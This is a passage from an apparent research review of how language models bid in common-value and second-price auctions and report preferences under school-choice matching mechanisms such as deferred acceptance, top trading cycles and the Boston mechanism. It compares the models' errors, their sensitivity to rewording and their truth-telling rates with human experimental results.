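At a signal of $40 it recommends a bid of $30, which is more than the item can be worth, and at $20 it recommends about $45. The lowest bid it recommends at any signal is about $29.50, so a bidder who followed it would lose money every time she won.

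The appendix also lists b*(x) = x, which is labeled first-price but is presumably the benchmark for second-price auctions. If so, a bidder who simply bid her signal would have a deviation of zero, while one who bid the equilibrium amounts in the table above would deviate by about $10 on average. GPT-5-mini's low second-price deviation would then mean that it bid closer to its signal than the other models did, which is little evidence of better reasoning.

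The code may handle these cases differently from the printed formulas. The percentages also use a different scale from the private-value ones, since Shah and colleagues divide by the gap between the highest and lowest benchmark bids instead of by the average. A deviation of 30.2 percent here therefore can't be compared directly with one of 0.08 percent there. Winners' gains or losses would show whether GPT-5-mini suffers from the winner's curse, but the study reports winners' profits only for GPT-4o.

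### GPT-4o's winners lose money

Those profits do not depend on any benchmark formula:

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | Winners with a profit | Second-price: average profit | Winners with a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

The highest signal is more misleading when there are more bidders, so GPT-4o should lower its bids further in larger auctions, but it does not lower them enough. People made the same mistake in a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, in which winners lost an average of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

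If these auctions used the same value range as the main panel, GPT-4o corrected for some of the bias, because four bidders who bid their signals would have lost $12 on average. But V averages $24.50, so an average loss of $5.55 implies an average winning bid of about $30, which is more than any item in the auction could be worth. A bidder who ignored her signal and always offered $24 could never lose more than $4.

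### Equilibrium bidders facing language models

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests whether the equilibrium bid is still a good choice against such rivals. ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in its common-value auctions against two kinds of computer agents that stand in for people: simulated bidders and bidders that follow the equilibrium rule.

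Both models deviate systematically from equilibrium. When their estimates are high, they shade their bids somewhat but still bid high enough to suffer the winner's curse. When their estimates are low, they adjust too little for the likelihood that these are underestimates. In the example above, a signal of $5 must be at least $15 too low, so a bidder who sees it should bid far above it.

Showing the models the results of earlier auctions made the winner's curse less severe, but GPT-4o did not improve over 15 rounds of private-value auctions. This may be because a winner who overbids in a private-value auction usually still makes a profit, though a smaller one than she could have, whereas the winner's curse causes a loss.

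The study also finds that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to language models, particularly when they bid aggressively. It is an even weaker reply in larger auctions and when the value is more uncertain. In the private-value auctions, a bidder did best by bidding two thirds of her value, even against rivals who overbid. When the value is common, rivals' mistakes also change what a bidder learns by winning.

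*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a simple example from a 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel. Two bidders in a second-price auction have signals x and y, each drawn uniformly between 1 and 4, and the item is worth x + y. In equilibrium, each bids twice her own signal. If the rival bids 2y, the bidder with signal x makes a profit of x + y − 2y = x − y when she wins, and a bid of 2x wins exactly when this profit is positive.

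If the rival ignores what winning reveals and bids her average estimate of the value, y + 2.5, the first bidder earns x + y − (y + 2.5) = x − 2.5 whenever she wins, whatever y is. With a signal of 2 she loses 0.5 on every win, so she should bid low enough never to win. The equilibrium bid of 4 is too high, because it wins one time in six. With a signal of 3 she gains 0.5 on every win, so she should bid at least 6.5 to be sure of winning. The equilibrium bid of 6 is too low, because it loses one time in six.

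Real rivals may fall between these extremes. In Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's model, described in *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), a parameter χ measures how much bidders neglect the link between rivals' bids and rivals' information, from 0 for a fully rational bidder to 1 for the naive rival above. In this game, bidders who share the same χ bid (1 − χ) × 2x + χ × (x + 2.5). Someone who could roughly estimate a language model's χ could choose a better bid against it. But the ICLR study's evidence comes from simulated people, so it does not show whether real people would find or use such bids.

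### Why reasoning might help less

If GPT-5-mini's common-value bids really are worse than its private-value bids, the lack of a dominant strategy may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it. Even second-price auctions have no dominant strategy when the value is common. *Cursed Rationalizability* shows that in Avery and Kagel's game, cautious, rational play by both bidders rules out so little that a bidder with a signal of 3 could still bid anything from 4 to 7. But a first-price auction with private values has no dominant strategy either, and GPT-5-mini bid within about a cent of equilibrium there.

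Estimating the value may be the harder part. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) supports this for people. Its subjects overbid heavily in common-value auctions, but they bid in line with equilibrium in auctions with the same strategic structure where the common unknown was the probability of winning a prize. The paper separated the steps of the decision and traced the difference to how subjects estimated the item's value, since they bid similarly in both kinds of auction once they had an estimate. GPT-4o's winning bids of around $30 also look like an estimation error, because no belief about rivals could justify them.

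Language models may also fail to use what they have worked out. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games with hidden information. They found gaps between what a model observes, what it internally represents as true and what it does. A model with this problem could represent the value range correctly and still bid $30.

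The need to predict rivals could also matter. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sent more trips to a state won it. The game has no dominant strategy because the best division depends on everyone else's. Human entries took all ten top places, even when there were as many language-model entries as human ones. Deeper reasoning about opponents gave no clear advantage unless it reached the right depth. This is only indirect evidence about auctions, because the players had no signals to interpret.

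Teo's point about textbook answers suggests that a model might also recall the usual correction for three bidders, which is to subtract half the error limit, here $10, from the signal. It would then bid up to $30 on a signal of $40, although the item cannot be worth more than $29. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* describes auctions in which bidders disagree about which circumstances make the item valuable, so winning is good news and the correction is upward instead of downward.

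Shah and colleagues' results rule out the first explanation as the sole cause but cannot otherwise separate the explanations. GPT-5-mini always played against copies of itself, so a high bid could reflect a poor estimate of the value or an expectation that the copies would bid high. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking the model for its estimate before it bids, then having it bid against programmed rivals whose bidding rule it knows.

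## Errors that appear when the rules are reworded

Asking a model to explain itself before it bids can help separate a bad calculation from a reasonable guess about rivals. Zhu and colleagues had each model write a short plan before every bid in auctions with private values. They collected 21,990 plans from four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) and 5,985 from four newer ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The older models mostly planned to bid below value, regardless of the payment rule. The newer models nearly always bid their value in a second-price auction, but a change of wording led Claude Sonnet 5 to work out its bid for a different type of auction.

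### What the older models planned

A program searched each plan for 18 kinds of phrase, such as a worry about overpaying, and then sorted the plans by their main idea. The most common idea in second-price auctions was to keep a profit margin. With an item worth $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. This is sensible in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below value doesn't increase the margin. Keeping a profit margin was the main idea in 63 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's plans, 38 percent of GPT-4o's, 37 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's and 2 percent of Gemma's.

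The most common aim in Gemma's plans was to avoid overpaying, which appeared in 38 percent of them and in 28 percent of GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.0 Flash once bid $43.90 for an item worth $44 to avoid "risking a loss", although a bid of $44 could not have lost money. A smaller group of plans started from a guess about rivals. In one, GPT-4o valued the item at $33, assumed that the others would bid $25 to $30, and bid $31. By contrast, the main idea in 30 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's plans was to bid aggressively or improve the chance of winning, which fits its tendency to overbid.

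Bidding ten cents below value costs almost nothing, and when plans said they would shade (bid below value), the bids were on average only $1.84 below value. The errors were much larger in the 4,541 plans that did not relate the bid to the bidder's value at all, where bids averaged $4.84 too low. Gemma wrote more than half of these plans, and its bids in them averaged $6.05 below value.

### One plan for three payment rules

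GPT-4o also bid in first-price and third-price auctions, which shows whether its strategy changes with the payment rule. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the bidder's value, so she should bid more than the item is worth to her.

| Winner pays | GPT-4o plans that state an intent to shade | GPT-4o's average bid, as a share of value | Predicted share with three bidders |
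|---|---|---|---|
| Own bid | 66% | 82% | 67% |
| Second-highest bid | 68% | 88% | 100% |
| Third-highest bid | 60% | 88% | 200% |

GPT-4o's stated plan to shade its bids, or bid below its value, hardly changes across the three rules, although shading is right under only one of them. Its bids rise by 6 percentage points between the first-price and second-price auctions, while theory calls for a rise of 33. The prompt stated the payment rule each time, but only 9 percent of GPT-4o's plans under the standard second-price wording restated it correctly.

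In a smaller test of the other three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash aimed to keep a margin or avoid overpaying in 75 percent of its plans for first-price auctions, 80 percent for second-price and 87 percent for third-price. Gemma's bids fell when they should have risen, from 85 percent of value in first-price auctions to 82 percent in second-price and 75 percent in third-price. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed some sensitivity to the rule, bidding 98 percent of value in first-price auctions and 107 percent in the other two.

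### Newer models argue from the rule

In second-price auctions, the newer models often wrote out the standard proof that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Zhu and colleagues classify 55 percent of GPT-5's plans as mainly a formal argument of this kind, compared with 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 36 percent of GPT-5 mini's and 12 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. No older model exceeds 1.2 percent. Many of the remaining plans only assert that truthful bidding is best, including 52 percent of GPT-5 mini's.

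Under the standard wording, the newer models' average error was only about $0.03, and a model could bid well without writing out the argument for truthful bidding. Only 38 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans made that argument, formally or informally, yet its bids were also close to value.

### The "price to win"

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, proposed a way of describing mechanisms that should make honesty look safe. The description first sets out which outcomes other people's reports leave open to a participant, then how her own report selects among them. For a second-price auction, it defines a bidder's "price to win" as "the highest bid placed by any other player". If she bids more than this price, she wins and pays it; otherwise, she pays nothing.

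This is the same auction in different words. Suppose a bidder values the item at $40 and her rivals bid $25 and $31. Her price to win is $31, the highest rival bid, so if she bids $40 she wins and pays $31. This is the second-highest bid overall, as it must be whenever she wins, because her own bid is then the highest. The new wording also makes it plainer that she cannot change the price. Her bid only accepts or refuses a price that others have set, and a bid of $40 accepts any price below her value and refuses any price above it.

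Zhu and colleagues replaced the usual payment rule in the prompt with this description. The table gives the average distance between bid and value.

| Model | Standard wording | "Price to win" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.00 | $8.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.12 | $2.24 |
| GPT-5 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.00 | $0.00 |

With the new description, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to an average error of $8.70, more than twice that of the older models. In its plans, it mistakenly treats the auction as first-price and correctly derives the equilibrium for that auction, which is to bid two thirds of one's value. The researchers found 145 such plans, mostly under this wording. Values average $24.50, so a bidder who always followed the two-thirds rule would miss by $8.17 on average. This is close enough to Sonnet 5's error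 to suggest that it made the same mistake in nearly every auction with the new description.

The mistake is expensive for a bidder whose rivals bid truthfully. With two such rivals and values between 0 and 49, a bid of b earns an average of

(vb² − 2b³/3) / 49².

Her expected profit is v³/3 divided by 49² when she bids her value v, and 20v³/81 divided by 49², which is 26 percent less, when she bids two thirds of it. If all three bidders make the same mistake, as copies of one model might, the seller bears the cost instead. The bidder with the highest value still wins but pays only two thirds of the second-highest value, so the seller's average revenue falls from $24.50 to about $16.30.

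The older models' small increase in error could easily be due to chance. Rewording may have affected them less because they made little use of the payment rule. A model that plans to bid slightly below value in every auction will bid about the same even if it misreads how the winner pays. Sonnet 5 chooses its strategy to suit the type of auction it has identified, so misidentifying the auction changes every bid.

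Some people misread the restated rule in the same way. Gonczarowski and colleagues tested the traditional and new descriptions on 200 online participants, who each bid ten times in a five-bidder auction against randomly generated rivals. The new description made no detectable difference to bidding: 34 percent of bids were within 10 cents of value, compared with 37 percent under the traditional one. But in the comprehension questions, 18 of the 100 people who saw the new description gave their own bid as the price they would pay, compared with 8 of the 100 who saw the traditional one, a suggestive difference (p = 0.06). The same style of description did help with a voting rule, where it raised the share of votes for the participant's best option from 70 to 80 percent.

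It is unclear why Sonnet 5 treated the auction as first-price. One reason may be that the new wording drops the phrase "second-highest bid", the most obvious clue to the textbook answer. Another possible cause is the phrase "price to win". In government contracting, it means the offer a company expects to need to beat its competitors, and the winner is often paid what it offered. No experiment has separated these two explanations. A simple first test would keep the new description but add a sentence stating that the price equals the second-highest bid.

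*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a similar failure in probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. When the problem was altered so that switching became the wrong choice, several models still recommended it. They treated the altered puzzle as the famous one. Sonnet 5's error is odder because the auction had not changed, and the model mistook one textbook problem for a similar one. This error supports Teo's worry that near-perfect play may depend on recognising a standard game.

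Not all reasoning-era models share this weakness, since both GPT-5 models were unaffected. There is also no sign that size protects against it, because GPT-5 mini did as well as the larger GPT-5. The models that failed are from Anthropic and Google, and the two unaffected models are from OpenAI. Training could explain this split, but so could many other differences between the developers' models. The test also covers only one rewording, and a different one might cause errors in GPT-5 but not in Sonnet 5.

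### Wordings based on a clock

Sonnet 5 was also sensitive to wording in the ascending clock auction. Its average error was $0.49 with the plain description of independent values and $2.12, or about four price steps, with a description of values that share a common component. Shah and colleagues' version of the second description tells bidders that their value is the sum of a common amount and a personal adjustment, and that they will not learn the two parts separately. They do learn the total, so the best strategy is still to quit when the price reaches it. A model that overlooked this might treat the item as having an uncertain common value, but the bids alone are not enough to confirm that Sonnet 5 did so.

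Describing the auction as a clock can also improve bids. Shah and colleagues kept the sealed second-price auction but told models that their bid would serve as an automatic exit price in a simulated clock. The percentages below give the scaled deviation first, then the share of bids within 2 percent of value.

| Model | Error, standard wording | Error, clock wording | Near-truthful bids, standard | Near-truthful bids, clock |
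|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 22% |

GPT-4o and Gemma improved considerably. Claude's average error fell slightly, but its bids went from a mix of high, low and exact to consistently a little too low. Gemini's error nearly doubled. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini was already the closest to truthful and had the least to gain, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a larger error. The newer models kept bidding close to their value when Zhu and colleagues gave them clock-style descriptions of the sealed auction.

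Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, suggests why a clock might help people. A bidder can find the dominant bid by comparing each bid with its neighbours. Bids of $40 and $41 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is at about that level, so she has only one case to consider. A clock draws attention to this comparison by moving one step at a time. The "price to win" description still asks for a complete bid at once, so on this theory there is no reason to expect it to help in the same way. But the theory concerns people who find it hard to compare many cases, and Sonnet 5 did not have that difficulty because its mistake came earlier, when it identified the rules.

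In other games, too, the effect of rewording varies between models. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) changed the description of a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 66 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. An earlier release of the study had reported a different result because of a bug in the analysis. A limit of 1,024 tokens had also caused some models to return empty answers, which the scoring program silently replaced with fixed moves. A reasoning model can easily use up such a limit before it answers, so an apparent wording effect or strategic habit may come from the scoring program.

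### What a short plan can reveal

When the older models' plans named a dollar amount, that amount closely predicted the actual bid, with a correlation of at least 0.97 for every model. Most errors were therefore already in the plan and did not arise when the model turned the plan into a bid.

Even so, the plan can evidently leave out ideas the model used in reaching its decision and include ideas it did not use. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what she pays. The older models' average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the point. Another prompt asked for the worst case of each possible bid. The share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the average error fell only from $3.24 to $3.07. Prompts to think about rivals' bids made the bidding worse overall.

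A newer model may also do much of its reasoning before it starts the plan, which makes the plan closer to a summary. Even a long written derivation does not always determine the bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* examines 3,519 traces in which small reasoning models calculated the value of the best available bid and ranked it first. In some of these traces, the model still chose another bid.

Scoring plans by keyword also introduces errors. The program ignores negation, so a plan that rejects shading because it "only increases the chance of losing" can count as a plan to shade. This made 198 of the 558 GPT-5 plans with a stated intention look inconsistent with the bid, even though all 198 bids were within 50 cents of value. The "price to win" description removes the words "second-highest" from the prompt, so a drop in the number of plans that use them is weak evidence of a change in understanding.

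To check the keyword program's labels, Zhu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 2,573 plans without seeing the bids. The two agreed on 64 percent of the plans when both used broad categories, and on 43 percent when they used all ten. The model rarely distinguished between keeping a margin and avoiding overpayment, so the separate percentages for those two habits are unreliable. It also relabelled many formal proofs as informal statements, which makes the combined share of formal and informal arguments a safer comparison. That share still differs greatly between newer and older models. It is 82 percent for GPT-5 and 88 percent for GPT-5 mini, against 9 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest of the older models. Sonnet 5's combined share of 71 percent overstates its understanding, because the formal category includes its derivations for the wrong auction.

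## Preference reports in matching mechanisms

A model can tell the truth in a matching mechanism without any calculation, by copying its true preferences from the prompt. A high truth-telling rate may therefore mean that the model understands why honesty is safe, or only that it copied the list. The experiment by Hoshino and colleagues helps separate these possibilities because it tests the same models in five mechanisms, including one that often rewards lying.

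Each market has five agents who submit rankings and five employers or schools with one place each. Every agent knows the rules, everyone's true preferences and all the priorities, which makes a profitable lie as easy as possible to find. The researchers wrote five sets of preferences and presented each as a job market, a high-school admission and a nursery-school allocation. They ran every combination 100 times each with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced 75,000 rankings, but from only 375 distinct situations per model, so the results are better evidence of how consistently a model handles these markets than of how it would do in others.

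### Three more ways to assign places

Besides deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism, the study uses three more rules. One of them, random serial dictatorship, puts the students in random order, and each in turn gets the highest-ranked school on her list that still has room. Priorities don't affect the assignment, and a false ranking either leaves a student's school unchanged or gets her one she likes less.

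Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Wherever the pointing forms a loop, every student in it gets the school she points to and leaves. The mechanism is strategy-proof because a school keeps pointing to a student until one of them leaves, so she can try for her favourite first without losing the chance to trade later.

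Deferred acceptance can produce an inefficient assignment, and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance corrects this. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, call an assignment efficient if no other would make some students better off and none worse off. In New York's 2006–7 high-school match, about 4,300 students could have moved to schools they preferred without hurting anyone else, according to a study cited by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten in *School Choice with Consent* (2024).

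One of the preference sets, which Hoshino and colleagues took from that paper, shows how much the rules matter:

| Student | True ranking | | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D, B, E | | A | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 |
| 2 | B, D, A, E, C | | B | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | D, A, B, C, E | | C | 3, 2, 4, 5, 1 |
| 4 | C, A, B, E, D | | D | 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 | C, B, A, D, E | | E | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |

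If everyone is truthful, the students get these choices:

| Student | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Top trading cycles | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| 2 | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 3 | 4th | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 4 | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 5 | 4th | 3rd | 5th | 5th |

Under deferred acceptance, school C rejects student 5, and her next applications start a chain of rejections that leaves every student with their third choice or worse. Student 1 prolongs the chain because A and then B hold a place for her and reject other students to make room, but she loses both places and ends up at E. The efficiency-adjusted rule finds these temporary placements, removes B and then A from student 1's list, and reruns the procedure. She still gets E, and everyone else gets a school they prefer.

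Under top trading cycles, student 3 has the highest priority at C but wants D, and student 4 has the highest priority at D but wants C, so they swap. Students 1 and 2 then make a similar trade over A and B, and student 5 gets what is left.

The efficiency-adjusted rule is not strategy-proof, because a false ranking can change which claims the rule cancels. But profitable lies are hard to find, and in three of the five preference sets nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is truthful. The Flemish education ministry has taken first steps towards using the rule.

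### How often the models told the truth

The human comparison comes from Cerrone and colleagues. Hoshino and colleagues reused that study's instructions for the two versions of deferred acceptance. The comparison covers the two preference sets in which some agents can gain by lying about their preferences under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof | Language models | People |
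|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The figures for random serial dictatorship cover all five sets, and the human range comes from other experiments with different instructions.

Hoshino and colleagues predicted before collecting data that models would lie more than people under the efficiency-adjusted rule, because the models would notice that lying can benefit them. Instead, the models lied less than people under both that rule and ordinary deferred acceptance. The models were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, as theory would suggest, while people showed the reverse pattern.

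The Boston rate is far lower, but the paper plots it without giving a number. Its summary table reports truth-telling averages of about 61 percent over all conditions. Those averages are too low to cover only the five mechanisms when four of them have rates near 90 percent. The table probably also includes the study's two negotiation markets, where nobody submits a ranking, and counts them as zeros. If so, the Boston rate is roughly 55 percent.

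In those negotiation markets, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and made their own matches. When conversation partners were random, at most 60 percent of trials in any setting ended in a stable matching. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. Negotiation worked better when agents chose whom to approach, and in a few settings it did about as well as deferred acceptance.

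Many of the false rankings under deferred acceptance must have been harmless. If each of five agents is independently truthful 95 percent of the time, all five are truthful in only 77 percent of markets. A false ranking often doesn't change the outcome, for instance when an agent reorders places it could never get.

### How low is the human rate?

The gap between 95 and 55 percent depends heavily on the choice of human study. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) tested 324 parents, who each ranked seven schools once and could earn £55 for getting their first choice. Only 26 percent were truthful under deferred acceptance and 29 percent under the efficiency-adjusted rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In earlier experiments on deferred acceptance, the share of truthful participants ranged from 16 percent to more than 90 percent.

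Some of this variation comes from the task. The parents ranked seven schools, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways, while five schools can be ordered in only 120, so the parents had more ways to misreport their preferences. They also had incomplete information. Cerrone and colleagues' subjects knew everything about the market, as the models did, but they played 20 rounds and the models played one. The models are probably more truthful than most people in this market, but their lead can't be summarized in a single number.

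Freer and colleagues gave their subjects a test of abstract reasoning, and those with higher scores submitted truthful rankings less often under every mechanism. Their untruthful rankings did little damage under deferred acceptance, but high scorers tended to end up with worse schools under the efficiency-adjusted rule, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Most subjects seemed to understand the rules, since 88 percent passed a comprehension quiz.

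Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people default to reporting their preferences truthfully under the efficiency-adjusted rule because it is too complicated to manipulate. A clever participant who tries to manipulate it may well do worse than one who reports truthfully.

### Did the lies pay?

Under the Boston mechanism, participants often do better by misreporting their preferences, so a low truth-telling rate could be a sign of skill. Chen and Sönmez (2006) found that people misreport a great deal under these rules. People are less good at choosing which false ranking to submit. Hoshino and colleagues cite Featherstone and Niederle (2016), whose subjects often misreported under Boston but did not arrive at the false rankings that were optimal in theory.

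Lying seems to have helped the models. In an exploratory analysis, Hoshino and colleagues compared each agent's match with the one it would have received if everyone had been truthful. Agents that lied under Boston often got a better match, and the researchers single out three agents, including student 5 in the example above, whose lies usually led to a match that was at least as good.

If everyone is truthful, student 5 applies to C and loses to student 4, and by then the only school with space is E, her last choice. D is her fourth choice, but she has priority there over student 3, the only student who truthfully ranks it first. If student 5 ranks D first, she gets it, and student 3 gets her last choice instead of her first. The same lie would not help student 5 under top trading cycles, because students 3 and 4 would still swap and leave her with E.

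The other two agents are in a different preference set, and the published preferences show that they are in the same position. If everyone reported truthfully, they would be the only two rejected in the first round, and they would end up with their fourth and last choices. By ranking another option first, one can get its third choice instead of its fourth, and the other can get its second instead of its last. The models therefore lied where lying could help, which copying the preference list cannot explain.

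This analysis compares the actual outcome with a market in which everyone is truthful. To test whether an agent's own lie helped her, it should compare her actual match with the one she would have got by telling the truth while the others reported as they did, because an agent can also gain from someone else's lie. Each of the three agents above could improve her match by lying even if all the others were truthful, so their gains do not depend on other agents' lies. For the rest, it is less certain than the chart suggests that lying helped.

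Lying was much less successful under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Even in the two preference sets where some agents could gain by lying, it often led to a worse match. Hoshino and colleagues take the lower truth-telling rate under this rule as a sign that models detect and exploit its flaws. But their analysis better fits the explanation that the models detected that lying might help but could not work out how to lie successfully. Freer and colleagues' high-scoring subjects may have made the same mistake.

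### Why Gemini lied under top trading cycles

Lying can never help a participant under top trading cycles, but Gemini reported its true preferences only about 70 to 90 percent of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was mostly more truthful under top trading cycles than under the adjusted rule, as theory predicts. Both models were even more truthful under deferred acceptance. People do not seem to find top trading cycles especially hard. In one experiment that Hoshino and colleagues cite, 87 to 96 percent of participants were truthful.

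A high truth-telling rate under the efficiency-adjusted rule is unsurprising, because nobody can gain by lying in three of the five preference sets and only some agents can in the other two. A perfectly rational agent would therefore usually have no reason to lie. This explains part of the anomaly, but not why Gemini lied under top trading cycles, where a rational agent also has no reason to lie.

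The prompts offer one explanation. The description of the efficiency-adjusted rule includes a note that the automatic waiver "will never change your final admission" but may help others. The description of top trading cycles contains no such reassurance. A single sentence of this kind can have a large effect, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the study discussed above, found with ordinary deferred acceptance. When they told four older models that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate", the average error in the rankings fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. (Prompts to plan ahead or to think about rivals made the rankings worse.)

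Gemini may also have mistaken the mechanism for another one. Textbooks describe top trading cycles in terms of pointing and trading. The prompt instead describes applications that companies receive and job seekers who are "permanently admitted", a phrase that also appears in the description of the Boston mechanism. A model that thought it was in a version of the Boston mechanism would have good reason to misreport its preferences. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar error in auctions, when Claude Sonnet 5 read an unfamiliar description of the second-price rule as a first-price auction. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure was too complex or that the models reasoned too much about strategy, but they could not tell which. Rerunning the experiment with a textbook description, and then with a reassuring note, would test the first two explanations.

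GPT-5.2 in particular reported its preferences less truthfully when the market was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, even though the rules and preferences were identical and only the names changed. This happened under both versions of deferred acceptance and under top trading cycles.

The prompt printed in the appendix for deferred acceptance repeats the rules of the efficiency-adjusted version, including the waiver. This apparent mistake matters for all these comparisons. If the models had received the same text for both mechanisms, their truth-telling rates should have been about the same, but the rates differed significantly in nearly every setting. The error is therefore probably in the printed appendix and not in the experiment.

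### Understanding, memory or habit

GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", so its high truth-telling rates did not depend on extended reasoning before the answer. It may still have done some thinking, because the paper mentions thoughts that the agents wrote down. Reasoning training could also have helped, since it may improve a model's answers even when the user turns extended reasoning off.

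Gemini's thinking setting is unknown because the paper doesn't list it among the model's parameters. By default, Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusts how long it thinks. If the researchers kept this default, the model that could reason at length misreported its preferences more under top trading cycles than the other model did. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that reasoning increased misreporting.

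Results from older models suggest that even reasoning training is unnecessary for truthful ranking in a simple market. Zhu and colleagues had their four older models rank four schools under deferred acceptance, with a short explanation before each ranking. They measured error as the share of school pairs that a ranking put in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so any false ranking has an error of at least one sixth, and the share of false rankings is at most six times the average error.

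| Model | Average error | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | at least 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | at least 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | at least 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | at least 54% |

GPT-4o was thus about as truthful as the newer models in Hoshino and colleagues' markets, although it often underbid in second-price auctions. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate of the four in those auctions but the worst at ranking schools, so skill in one strategy-proof mechanism does not seem to carry over to another. The order of the models also does not support an effect of size, since Gemma 3 27B beat two of the three commercial models.

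None of the four models made errors when the mechanism used yes-or-no questions instead of requiring a full ranking. But the prompt included the model's preference order and a question about whether a certain school was its favourite among those remaining, so the model could answer correctly by reading the list, without understanding why honesty was safe.

The newer models may well report their preferences honestly because they remember what they learned about these mechanisms in training, rather than because they understand the rules. Hoshino and colleagues report that agents sometimes named the mechanism and mentioned dominant strategies in their written thoughts, although the prompts did neither. Deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism are standard examples in market design, and a model could have learned from the literature that honesty is best under deferred acceptance and risky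 under the Boston mechanism. The researchers see this as an opportunity, since designers could publish explanations of their rules for future models to learn from.

However, knowing that the Boston mechanism rewards strategic ranking does not tell a model which false ranking to submit. It still has to find the school where its priority will get it in, and the three agents above often did. Recall also poorly explains Gemini's behaviour under top trading cycles, which textbooks just as routinely describe as strategy-proof, unless the unusual description kept Gemini from recognising the mechanism.

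Habit could also explain truthful reports. Guillen and Veszteg (2019) recount that economists have used the higher truth-telling rates under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles as evidence for strategy-proof design, but a person who sees no way to gain may report honestly by default. The registered plan for a laboratory experiment, *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* (no date given), addresses this by giving people either deferred acceptance or a reversed version in which the truth is not the best report, with or without help from a chatbot. Someone who follows the incentives should report differently under the two rules, whereas someone who is honest by habit will report truthfully under both. A reversed rule would also be a good test for language models because it is much rarer in textbooks than the Boston mechanism.

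No published study appears to have switched reasoning on and off in the same model while it submitted rankings to a matching mechanism. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out the strongest reasoning models, and Hoshino and colleagues did not vary GPT-5.2's effort setting. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) tests models on solving matching problems, which is a different task from deciding what to report. An inexpensive experiment could fill this gap by running GPT-5.2 in the same markets at several effort levels. It would test whether the model stops lying under top trading cycles and whether its lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule begin to improve its match.

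## Whether more reasoning before answering improves play

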